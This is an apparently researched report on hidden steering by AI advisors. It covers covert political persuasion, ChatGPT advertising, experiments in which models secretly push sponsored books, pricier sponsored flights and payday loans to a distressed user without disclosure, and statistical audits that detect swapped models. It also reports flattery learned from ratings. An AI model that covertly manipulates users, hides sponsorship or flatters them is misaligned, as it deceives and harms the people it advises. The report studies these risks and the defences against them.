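Suppose 100 million people use the same advisor and all vote in a referendum that would otherwise fail by 50.4% to 49.6%. A 1-point shift moves a million votes from No to Yes, and the proposal passes with 50.6%. Each vote that switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so the shift could reverse any result with a margin under 2 points. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect of this size could matter in a close election.

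The experiment doesn't justify the multiplication, however. The same confidence interval would allow anything from a loss of 1.6 million votes to a gain of 3.7 million. The assistant also argued against each person's existing view, whereas a provider that wanted a Yes would gain nothing from people already voting Yes. If the 1-point rate applied only to the other half, the provider would win about 500,000 votes, barely enough in this example.

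The researchers also steered conversations towards money, then surveyed participants about a policy on which few had strong feelings. Voters in a real campaign hear from both sides and usually know which party they prefer. No one knows whether the shift would have lasted until polling day, because Velez and colleagues cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later when they saw how small the effect was. Among 100 million users, someone might well expose the scheme during the campaign and turn voters against the side it was meant to help.

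The estimate could also be too low. The researchers deliberately kept the secret instruction restrained and didn't train the model to persuade. A provider could use a more aggressive instruction and train the model to persuade, at a greater risk of discovery.

### Warnings and knowledge of AI

A short warning can weaken AI persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants before a political conversation with an AI that models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings cut the change in opinion by 48% (interval 37% to 59%). Also telling participants which side the model would argue made no detectable difference. The warnings didn't significantly reduce participants' general trust in AI.

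Noticing bias without a warning seems to help less. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, the opinions of people who recognised that their model was biased shifted about as much as those of people who didn't. *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all* notes that in one of Epstein and Robertson's experiments, the opinions of the 8.6% who spotted the bias shifted even more than those of the rest. These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised warning, because people who spotted the bias may have seen more slanted material, which could itself have changed their minds. Fisher and colleagues found some signs that people who said they knew more about AI than most resisted better, but that was a correlation in a small sample.

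The provider also controls the screen where a warning would appear, and a provider that was secretly steering its users would be unlikely to show one. Schools, public agencies or phone makers could warn people instead. It isn't known whether a warning still works after a hundred days, or whether it would make people doubt accurate advice about vaccines as much as slanted advice about taxes.

### What remains untested

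Eight weeks is short compared with the years people may spend with one advisor. The participants had used this assistant for only a month when the slant began, and they knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material. Someone who has relied on the same advisor for work, health and family problems since school might trust it much more, or might have learned to ignore its asides.

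None of these studies tested covertly slanting an advisor's answers on dozens of subjects at once over a long period. A provider could favour one party's view of taxes, crime and schools by choosing which facts to mention first, without naming the party. Velez and colleagues point out that slanting many subjects would give auditors more chances to find the slant. It would also remove the main obstacle in their experiment, because many more conversations would touch on at least one of the subjects.

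The eight-week experiment is also weak evidence about the strongest models. Its assistant ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default, and only 28% of participants ever switched to the more capable Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate test of open persuasion about basic income, Claude shifted people's opinions by 0.82 standard deviations and DeepSeek by 0.56. A more capable model might also find more natural openings for a covert argument, or hide it better.

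## Advertising in AI conversations and experiments on steering purchases

Companies will pay to have their products recommended, so a provider can earn money more directly from steering purchases than from steering votes. It would also have many opportunities, since an estimated 30% to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, according to a figure cited in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026).

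In 2024, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that the company changed course after internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. On February 9, 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans.

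### How ChatGPT picks an ad

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) lists five principles, including the promise to keep labelled ads separate from answers. The company also promises to let users turn off personalisation and not to optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend in it. It says it sells ads to make AI more accessible.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT chooses an ad when a free user asks, for example, for Mexican dinner party recipes. While one system writes the answer, another turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and uses them to find ads on similar subjects. A language model trained for the purpose reads the chat and proposes candidates. Filters then remove ads that are irrelevant, break OpenAI's policies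 or have used up their budget. An auction picks the winner and sets the price, and a last check can suppress an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late. The ad appears below the answer, with a neutral introduction written by another model. The advertising services, models and code are separate from those that write answers, so the answer can appear on time even if the ad system fails.

Advertisers supply a "context hint" describing the conversations in which their product might be relevant. They can't buy exact keywords. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026) gives the limit for a hint as 280 characters. If personalisation is on, the system also uses the person's past chats and the ads they have clicked or hidden.

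OpenAI calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". In the usual form of such an auction, software multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the highest result wins. If a meal-kit company bids $5 per click with a relevance of 0.4, and a hot-sauce maker bids $4 with a relevance of 0.8, their results are 2.0 and 3.2. The hot-sauce maker wins despite its lower bid. It pays $2.50 per click (2.0 ÷ 0.8), just enough to match the meal-kit company's result.

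OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the test excluded health, mental health and politics, so the person asking about sleeping pills would see no ad. OpenAI made that promise only for the test, and its later help page for advertisers refers more generally to "sensitive user contexts". Sorting conversations by subject is also error-prone. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported in August that some ads had nothing to do with the conversation. Free users could opt out of ads in exchange for fewer daily messages.

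### Growth and new formats

By August 31, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI, though it had not yet collected that much. That rate is about $1 a year per weekly user, compared with $96 for a year of the Go plan in the United States. The ads had reached 89 countries by October.

OpenAI aims to earn $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). If its audience stayed at 1.2 billion users, meeting the 2030 target would require about $83 per user per year.

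ChatGPT's ads are no longer limited to a card at the bottom of the answer. In September, OpenAI began testing "Sponsored Agents" (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*). Someone who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business, so this format lets the advertiser talk to the user. In October, OpenAI was also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT is still processing a prompt (Schoon 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*).

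Google places ads in AI Overviews, the written summaries in its search results, and in AI Mode, its conversational search. It draws them from campaigns that companies already run, and Microsoft does the same in Copilot. In January 2026 Google said it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app, according to Fortune (2026). Perplexity, an AI search company, tried ads and dropped them, and Anthropic promised in February to keep ads out of Claude. A provider without ads has less reason to steer purchases, but it has to fund its free users another way.

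### Choosing a book with a sponsored assistant

Salvi and colleagues tested the effect of having the same model advise shoppers and sell to them. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 frequent readers of e-books browsed a real catalogue of Kindle titles and chose one to receive afterwards. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the titles, chosen at random, as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

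Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top. The rest talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which showed its suggestions in a swipeable row. The first version of the chat only put sponsored books first and kept their original descriptions. In the second, the model had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The third added "Sponsored" labels and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products. In the fourth, the model had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

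| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Chat, persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
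| Chat, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

Placement had little effect. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, and the rate with search was not significantly higher. The rate in the chat with placement alone was not significantly above the rate with search. A probable reason is that people could move past the first few books and judge the rest from unslanted descriptions. In Epstein and Robertson's search experiments, by contrast, the top pages themselves favored a candidate, and most participants knew little about the election, whereas readers usually know what kind of book they like.

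Active persuasion changed what people read about each book and more than doubled the share who chose a sponsored one. This effect did not differ significantly among the five models. Hiding the intent weakened the persuasion, presumably because the model had to hold back, but the hidden persuasion still led about 14 more people in 100 to choose a sponsored book than placement did.

Labels and a warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The standard errors imply a 95% interval from a reduction of about 12.5 points to an increase of about 1, so the result doesn't rule out a useful effect. But even a 12.5-point reduction would have left nearly half of the participants choosing a sponsored book. In the political experiments by Orchinik and Rand, by contrast, a short warning roughly halved the effect. People may see less need to resist a sales pitch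 for a novel they might enjoy.

The detection figures in the table come from Salvi and colleagues asking participants whether the system had favoured any products and, if so, which ones. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. Under hidden persuasion, 14.6% reported some bias. The scores imply that about 10% to 12% did so in the two versions with placement alone, where most of their guesses were wrong. Hidden persuasion therefore made people only slightly more suspicious than a reordered list did.

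### The dollar and the debriefing

After choosing, each participant could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the versions. Salvi and colleagues infer that the models created real interest, since people who had given in to pressure should have been more likely to take the cash.

The inference is reasonable, but the test compares the book with a dollar rather than with the book the person would have chosen without the persuasion. Little was also at stake, since most participants in every version preferred $1 to the book they had just picked, and almost everyone in a pilot took $2 instead. People may resist more when choosing a mortgage. The promoted books were also selected at random, which made the steering fairly harmless, whereas real sponsors have most reason to pay to promote products with high profit margins.

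The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again. In the persuasion versions, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 points from about a third, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, so some of them had apparently not connected the labels with the advice.

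Users of the chat versions were more satisfied than users of the search page, but no more confident that the book suited them. OpenAI reported in March that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". This is good evidence that people tolerate the visible ads, but such measures would probably miss hidden steering, which most participants in the book experiment neither noticed nor disliked.

### How readily models favour a sponsor

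A provider can steer purchases only if its model complies. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, and most of them recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

In the main test, the system prompt described the model as working for a travel site with three sponsoring airlines. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the options were two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700. The open-weight models recommended the expensive flight 47% of the time on average, with rates from 17% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini to 81% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. The OpenAI models recommended it 53% of the time.

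In another version, the user asked to book the cheaper flight by name. GPT-4o still brought up the sponsored airline in 79% of cases, and in 71% of those it did not clearly disclose the sponsorship.

The most worrying result involved a user in financial distress. When instructed to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest, both OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues scored these answers by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", which would also count answers that warned against the lenders. They checked 30 answers and estimated the resulting error at under 2%. That sample is too small to support the estimate, because the true rate could be as high as 10% even if none of the 30 was scored wrongly. But a 10% error would not change the conclusion.

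The reproduction also shows how easily a grading fault can distort such percentages. In an early attempt, the model that graded the answers ran out of space before reaching a verdict, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, when the original results implied about 65%. The tested models are small or old by late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to the models behind today's advisors. However, Salvi and colleagues' larger models did follow instructions to persuade, and a provider can train its own model to do so.

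### Asking for a table

A user can sometimes undo this steering with one sentence. Maier and colleagues added a request of about thirty tokens (word fragments) that asked for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. The rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero for the two OpenAI models.

The table probably works because it shows $600 next to $1,350, which makes it hard for the model to argue for the more expensive flight. It needs a clear measure such as price, so it is harder to use for novels or therapists. It must also include the better option. A provider could defeat it by leaving the cheap flight out of the search results, or perhaps by telling the model to choose columns that favour the expensive one. Maier and colleagues suggest price-comparison websites as another defence, but acknowledge that neither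 these sites nor better knowledge of AI would reliably protect the borrower in distress. Someone desperate for money may not think to ask for a table of alternatives to borrowing.

### What the money pays for

The best argument for ads is that they help pay for the free plan. Without them, OpenAI might give free users a weaker model or fewer messages, which would most hurt people who can't afford a subscription. Ads earn about $1 per user, which doesn't yet cover much of the cost, but they give OpenAI a reason to keep serving people who will never subscribe.

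A labelled card under an independent answer is closer to the placement versions that Salvi and colleagues tested than to what they found so effective. It is arguably milder than those versions, since the advisor doesn't present the advertised product as its own suggestion. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 61% figure to ChatGPT's ordinary ads. Sponsored Agents are closer to the version with labels and a warning, in which 55.5% chose a sponsored book, although people who have clicked an ad have already shown some interest in the product.

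But users can't check the separation, so they have to take OpenAI's word for it. Outsiders can study the visible ads, but an unlabelled preference inside an answer is much harder to find. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examined who sees the visible ads.

OpenAI could profit from such a preference even without a secret deal. Many advertisers pay per click, so if answers were slightly more favorable to the products advertised below them, clicks and revenue would rise. If OpenAI trained the model partly to increase ad revenue, the model could learn to favor those products without being instructed to, much as GPT-4o learned flattery from users' ratings. OpenAI's principles rule this out, but OpenAI can revise them.

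The incentive to steer users covertly grows with ad revenue, so a promise that costs OpenAI little today could become expensive to keep. In the earlier example, a company worth $500 billion had an expected loss of $2.5 billion from covert steering. If the steering doubled ad revenue for a year, the gain at the August rate would be $1 billion, too little to justify the risk. At the 2030 target, the gain would be $100 billion, more than the expected loss even if the company were by then worth ten times as much. However, the expected loss is based on invented percentages, and a provider would also risk prosecution for deceptive advertising.

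### A test in ordinary use

A field test of commercial steering would follow people for several months as they use an advisor for their own shopping. Researchers could build an assistant, as Velez and colleagues did for politics, and randomly assign consenting users to receive no ads, separate ads or recommendations that favour sponsors. They would need to record what people bought, what they paid, what they returned and whether a better product was available. The purchases should include some expensive ones, because how people choose between two novels they like equally is weak evidence of how they choose insurance.

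To check OpenAI's separation of ads from answers, an auditor could instead switch advertisers' campaigns on and off at random, ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions each time and count how often the answers recommend each brand. If answers normally recommend a brand 10% of the time, the auditor would need about 15,000 answers with the campaign on and 15,000 with it off to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 11%.

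An advertiser could run a small version of this experiment without OpenAI's help by scheduling its own campaign in randomly chosen weeks and questioning ChatGPT from free accounts. If the answers didn't change with the campaign, that would be reassuring about ordinary campaigns bought through the auction. It would not rule out a private agreement between OpenAI and a few large companies. To look for one, an auditor would need access to OpenAI's contracts and system prompts.

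## Statistical tests of which model is being served

Auditors of a hosted advisor's answers need to know which model wrote them, but they usually have only the provider's word for it. Researchers have therefore developed statistical tests that use the answers themselves to check whether the provider has substituted a different model.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. For a prompt x, the model the provider claims to serve gives each possible answer y a probability, P(y|x). The service gives the same answer an unknown probability, Q(y|x), and the user sees only samples from Q. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) treat the problem as a choice between two hypotheses, that P and Q are equal for every prompt or that they differ for at least some.

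A test flags a service when the samples would be unlikely if P and Q were equal. Its false-alarm rate is the share of honest services it flags, and its power is the share of dishonest ones it detects. Passing a test doesn't prove that a service is honest, because the auditor may have sent too few prompts or the wrong ones.

Suppose the named model answers an auditor's test questions correctly 95% of the time and a cheaper substitute 40%. If the provider diverts a tenth of requests to the substitute, accuracy falls to 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%. The auditor can detect this with about 125 questions, at a 5% false alarm rate and roughly 80% power. On average, the named model alone would get about 6 of them wrong and the mixture about 13, so the auditor would raise the alarm at 11 or more mistakes.

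The auditor needs many more questions when the difference is smaller. If the provider diverts only one request in a hundred, the number rises to about 10,000. If it diverts a tenth of requests but the substitute gets 85% of the questions right, the auditor needs about 3,100.

### Comparing samples of text

Accuracy is a crude measure, because two different models can score equally well. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the wording of the answers instead, and most later work builds on its test or competes with it.

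The auditor uses 25 snippets of Wikipedia text as prompts and, for each one, collects about ten continuations from the service and ten from a trusted copy of the model. A program then compares pairs of continuations of the same prompt and counts the positions where their tokens match. Suppose that two continuations from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, as do two from the service, but a continuation from the trusted copy and one from the service match at only 9. The distance between the two sources is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the same model had written all the continuations, the distance would be close to zero.

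To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the program repeatedly shuffles all the continuations into two random groups and recalculates the distance. It reports a difference if fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a distance of 6 or more.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77% against subtle changes such as quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. It detected nearly every swap of one model for another, except between closely related Llama models. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints, each of which was one company's API for one of Meta's open-weight Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by more than a completely different model would have.

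### Watching one service for changes

A provider can also change a model after users have come to rely on it. An auditor can test for this by comparing the service's current answers with its earlier ones, but has to repeat the test often enough that cost matters.

The cheapest method uses token probabilities. Before choosing a token, a model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs return the highest 5 to 20. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). The probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers averaged them over repeated requests and compared the averages from different periods. In controlled tests, this comparison could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a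 year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

Researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none. The test can't identify the cause of a change, so the researchers asked some of the providers. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it makes changes regularly. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, disclosed token probabilities.

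*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test by the same group that needs only the text of the answer. It uses prompts for which the two most probable first tokens are almost equally likely. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are, and at zero the model should always choose the most probable token. For most prompts one token is well ahead, so a slight change to the weights makes no visible difference. But if two tokens are tied, rounding errors decide between them, and a slight change to the weights can make the model choose the same one every time. The paper proves that as the temperature approaches zero, the ratio of signal to noise goes to zero when one token leads, but grows without limit for almost any change to the weights when two are tied.

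To find prompts for which two first tokens are about equally likely, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce different first tokens. The auditor sends five of these 50 times each as a baseline, then three times each at every later check. If the two tokens were exactly tied, an unchanged model would give the same token all three times for a given prompt in a quarter of checks, and for all five prompts in only about one check in a thousand.

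Suitable prompts were found for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate 23-day trial, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the host Together AI had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a newer and larger one.

### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests which model is being served by asking it factual questions. Nearly every good model gives the correct height of Mount Everest, so that question can't distinguish them. If a fact is too obscure, even the same model gives a different answer each time. The test therefore uses moderately obscure facts, for which a model repeats one answer that other models often don't give. That answer may be wrong, since the auditor checks only whether the service gives the same answer as the named model.

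The auditor first asks the named model, through its maker's API, to list obscure names with a number for each. A program turns these into questions, repeats them under different settings, and keeps only those that always get the same answer. It then puts the remaining questions to the named model again to measure how often its answers change. For GPT-5.4, this happened on 1.6% of 317 questions. The true rate could be higher than the measured one, so the test uses a cautious upper limit of about 4%. Finally, the auditor puts the questions to the suspect service and flags it if its answers differ from the named model's significantly more often than that limit.

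The researchers tried 155 substitutions among 16 models, each with a replacement that was cheaper or in the same price class. The test caught them all and raised no false alarms when each model was compared with itself. A second round with newer models produced no false alarms in 28 comparisons. Even with no false alarms in the two rounds' 44 comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 6.6%. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, excluding preparation of the questions.

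Substitution is harder to detect when the service diverts only some requests to another model. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the service had to divert at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the substitute, for the test to reach 95% power.

### Allowing for honest differences

Honest companies may serve the same model with different temperatures, system prompts or penalties for repetition. These settings change the text, so a sensitive test can wrongly flag an honest company. When Fang and colleagues varied the instructions, temperature and supporting documents for five genuine models, Model Equality Testing wrongly reported a substitution in 29 of 30 trials. Their own test made no such errors and still detected all 60 real substitutions.

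Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, build these differences into the hypothesis. They ask whether any of a set of legitimate configurations could have produced the answers. The auditor needs the named model's weights, which makes it possible to calculate how surprising that model would find each token in an answer. A token with probability q has a surprise of −log q, so an expected word scores close to zero and a very unlikely one scores high. For each answer the test calculates

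z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

If the named model wrote the answer, its z-score should usually be close to zero. A different temperature shifts the z-scores of the whole batch, so the test first finds the temperature at which they balance out. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. The threshold, the highest count that honest configurations would normally produce, was between 5 and 8 in every 200 answers.

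The researchers collected real answers from 26 endpoints that they considered honest based on the providers' descriptions and a short check. The test flagged each of these endpoints in at most 6.9% of simulated audits, within the researchers' limit of 10%. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. This cost less than $0.16 in API fees and took a few minutes on one graphics processor. When the researchers adjusted Model Equality Testing to tolerate the same legitimate differences, it never detected 10% substitution. They were promoting their own method, but their result and Fang and colleagues' comparison suggest that Model Equality Testing can't easily tolerate such differences and remain sensitive to substitution.

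Substitution remained almost undetectable in one case, when the previous version of the named model, Qwen3.8-27B, was served by its developer and wrote long answers. The test detected it at most 7% of the time, even when the previous version answered a quarter of the requests. The two versions are the same size, so a provider would probably save little by making this swap.

### Resellers

Resellers can profit by charging for an expensive model and serving a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Most of these researchers worked in places such as China, where some model makers don't sell access. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the study was written up.

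The researchers bought access to eight models from each of three popular resellers in late 2025. They used a program called LLMmap, which sends a service a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the model the reseller named.

The true number of substitutions could be well below 11. In the researchers' own controlled trial, LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time, which would produce less than one false alarm among 24. But in Fang and colleagues' tests, it wrongly flagged 5 of 16 honest endpoints, a rate that would produce seven or eight. Four of the 11 mismatches also pointed to a larger or newer model than the one named, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, which a provider would be unlikely to substitute to save money.

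An identification program matched two resellers' versions of GPT-5 most closely to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B, which is nearly as large as GLM-4-9B, got 3% on the same test. A model that small could hardly have written all the resellers' answers, so either the resellers sent it only some of the requests or the program misidentified the model.

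Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of questions from a medical licensing test correctly through Google's own API, but what all three resellers sold as the same model scored only about 37%. LLMmap still identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the time the model could spend reasoning, which would save money without changing which model it was. They stress that their evidence does not establish what the resellers intended.

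Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints on six reselling platforms and found 7 inconsistent with the named model. A 5% false-alarm rate would account for only one or two of these. Six of the seven were sold as Claude models, and two were close to the threshold. The platforms' versions of GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash all passed.

The rate of disagreement gives some idea of how much a platform may have substituted another model. On one platform, answers labelled Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the genuine model's on 48% of questions. Four other models differed from one another's recorded answers on 21% to 56%, so the platform may have replaced Opus completely. On another platform the rate was 20%, which would fit either a similar model answering every request or a very different one answering about a third of them.

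Seven platforms sold Claude at two prices. The test flagged the cheaper version of Opus on five of them and the more expensive version on one. But Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and loss of accuracy across their 24 endpoints, so paying more is not reliable protection.

### Closed models served by their makers

All these tests compare a service with a reference the auditor trusts. For an open-weight model, that can be a copy running on the auditor's own hardware. For a reseller of GPT-6 Astra, it can be OpenAI's API. But when OpenAI itself serves GPT-6 Astra, nobody outside the company has an independent copy to compare it with.

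An auditor could compare ChatGPT with OpenAI's API. If the API offered both GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna, the comparison might show which one free users are getting. But the auditor would find nothing wrong if OpenAI served a weaker model under the same name in both places.

The auditor's other option is to compare the service's current outputs with its earlier ones. This can show that a closed model has changed since the first sample, but it would miss a substitution that began on launch day, because the baseline would already include it.

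Detecting a change also doesn't show why it happened. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors endpoints by sending them the same prompts every few hours. In December 2025 the system detected a change at the hosting company Parasail, which said it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. That year, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure also made some of Claude's answers worse. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A user might be unable to tell such a bug from deliberate cost-cutting.

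These tests also can't confirm which system prompt a service uses. Fang and colleagues designed theirs so that the system prompt doesn't affect the result, so a service can pass with any instructions. Mei and colleagues' test flagged one provider that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. But an auditor who saw only the flag could not have known whether the provider had added a prompt or substituted the model, or what the prompt contained.

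All of these tests would probably miss an instruction that applies to a single subject. For example, telling the model to discourage sleeping pills has no obvious effect on how it continues a Wikipedia article. The tests would almost certainly also have missed the hidden weakening of Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic aimed it at so few requests. To find such a change, an auditor has to ask the model about the subject itself.

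Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test available to users is reliable against a determined provider.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cooperative provider could offer stronger evidence. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a trusted auditor train a small add-on for each model before launch. The add-on makes the model use a secret set of words more often when it summarises its reasoning for the user. Anyone with the secret key can later check whether a summary fits the model the provider claims to be serving. The check covers only the summary, so it doesn't establish which model wrote the answer.

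With a zero-knowledge proof, a provider could show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. It would first publish a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights, and then attach to an answer a mathematical proof that those weights produced it, which the user could check. An auditor would no longer need a copy of a closed model to check that the provider was still using the one it had committed to.

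These proofs take a great deal of computing. According to Chauvin and colleagues' paper on token probabilities, zkLLM, published in 2024, needed several minutes to produce one proof for a model with 13 billion weights. Later systems may be faster, but at that speed a provider could not prove every answer in a live conversation. TOPLOC, from 2025, greatly reduces the extra computing by comparing compact codes, but it also needs the provider's cooperation.

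A provider could instead generate proofs for only a random sample of answers, chosen afterwards by an auditor, as in the proposal for checking oracles. If each proof took five minutes, a sample of 300 would need 25 hours of computing. However, the provider would have to keep the conversations until the auditor chose the sample, which conflicts with deleting them promptly to protect privacy.

Even a perfect proof would show only that the committed weights had produced the answer. The developer could have trained a bias into those weights, and a system prompt would remain hidden unless the provider also committed to its text. Hardware attestation can provide similar evidence with far less computation, but users have to trust the chip's maker.

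## Security evidence on hosted services that cannot read users' queries

Hardware attestation can verify which model a provider runs and can also help keep the provider from reading users' questions. A few services decrypt each question only inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, even the machine's operating system can't read an enclave's memory, and debugging tools that could watch or alter a program don't work inside it.

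### From the phone to the enclave and back

Tinfoil is a small company that hosts open-weight models in enclaves. Its documentation describes roughly these steps for handling a query such as the question about sleeping pills.

The server's processor contains a secret key, built in by Intel or AMD, that the server's owner should be unable to extract. When the enclave starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the enclave's software, a short code that changes if any of that software changes. The enclave also creates a pair of encryption keys. It keeps the private key and puts the public key and the fingerprint in the attestation, a report that the processor signs.

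Before sending the question, the user's device fetches this report and checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker. It then looks for the fingerprint in a public log of approved software, which a company can add entries to but can't remove them from without detection. If the fingerprint isn't there, the device sends nothing. Otherwise, it encrypts the question with the public key from the report, so only that enclave can decrypt it.

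Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes two further protections in WhatsApp's version. The phone sends a random number that the report must contain, so nobody can reuse an old report. The question also travels through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Meta, and carries a credential that proves it comes from a genuine app without identifying the user. Meta therefore can't easily steer one person's questions to a machine it has tampered with.

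The enclave computes the answer, encrypts it for the user and keeps no record of the conversation, so WhatsApp's app has to send the earlier messages again with each new question. Tinfoil does keep some of the model's working state in the enclave's memory, usually for a few minutes, to reduce computation.

### Whom the user still has to trust

Attestation depends entirely on the chip maker's key. Meta states that defeating its attestation would require collusion with its hardware vendors, which it treats as outside its threat model. When Apple launched a similar service on its own chips, Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) objected that Apple effectively owned the attestation keys, which limited what attestation could guarantee users.

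The user also has to trust the software's developers, because attestation shows which program is running but not whether it keeps the user's questions private. An approved program could copy every question to another server. Outsiders can catch this only if they can inspect the program and someone does. Tinfoil publishes its code so that an auditor can rebuild the enclave's software and check that it has the same fingerprint. Without that step, outsiders can use the log to confirm which program a company approved, but not that the program matches the published code.

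The WhatsApp app that performs the checks is another weak point, because Meta writes both the app and the software in the enclave. A user who distrusts Meta is therefore relying on Meta's app to check Meta's software. Researchers can examine the app, but very few users could.

### Four services

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too complex for the models on its devices. It published the source code of key components and offered rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws, according to SecurityWeek. Apple has since extended the service to Google's data centres, where Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs handle the most demanding tasks. The models are Apple's, built with technology from Google's Gemini family.

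In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises researchers all the program files for the new system and access to live machines in a research mode. Apple keeps a tamper-evident list of the Google hardware it uses. For parts that could leak data, it bases attestation on at least two independent vendors, which partly addresses the objection that Apple held all the keys. But Apple planned to phase in the protections during a summer preview, so the first users didn't have all of them from the start.

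Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models for phone features. It uses AI chips in what Google's *Private AI Compute* calls Titanium Intelligence Enclaves. Google designs the chips, trains the models and owns the data centre, so users rely on one company for almost everything. Outsiders can read the code that sets up the encrypted connection, and Google hired a security firm, NCC Group, to examine the rest. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the project, according to NCC Group (2025). They didn't examine the phone apps or the part of the system that depends on AMD's enclaves.

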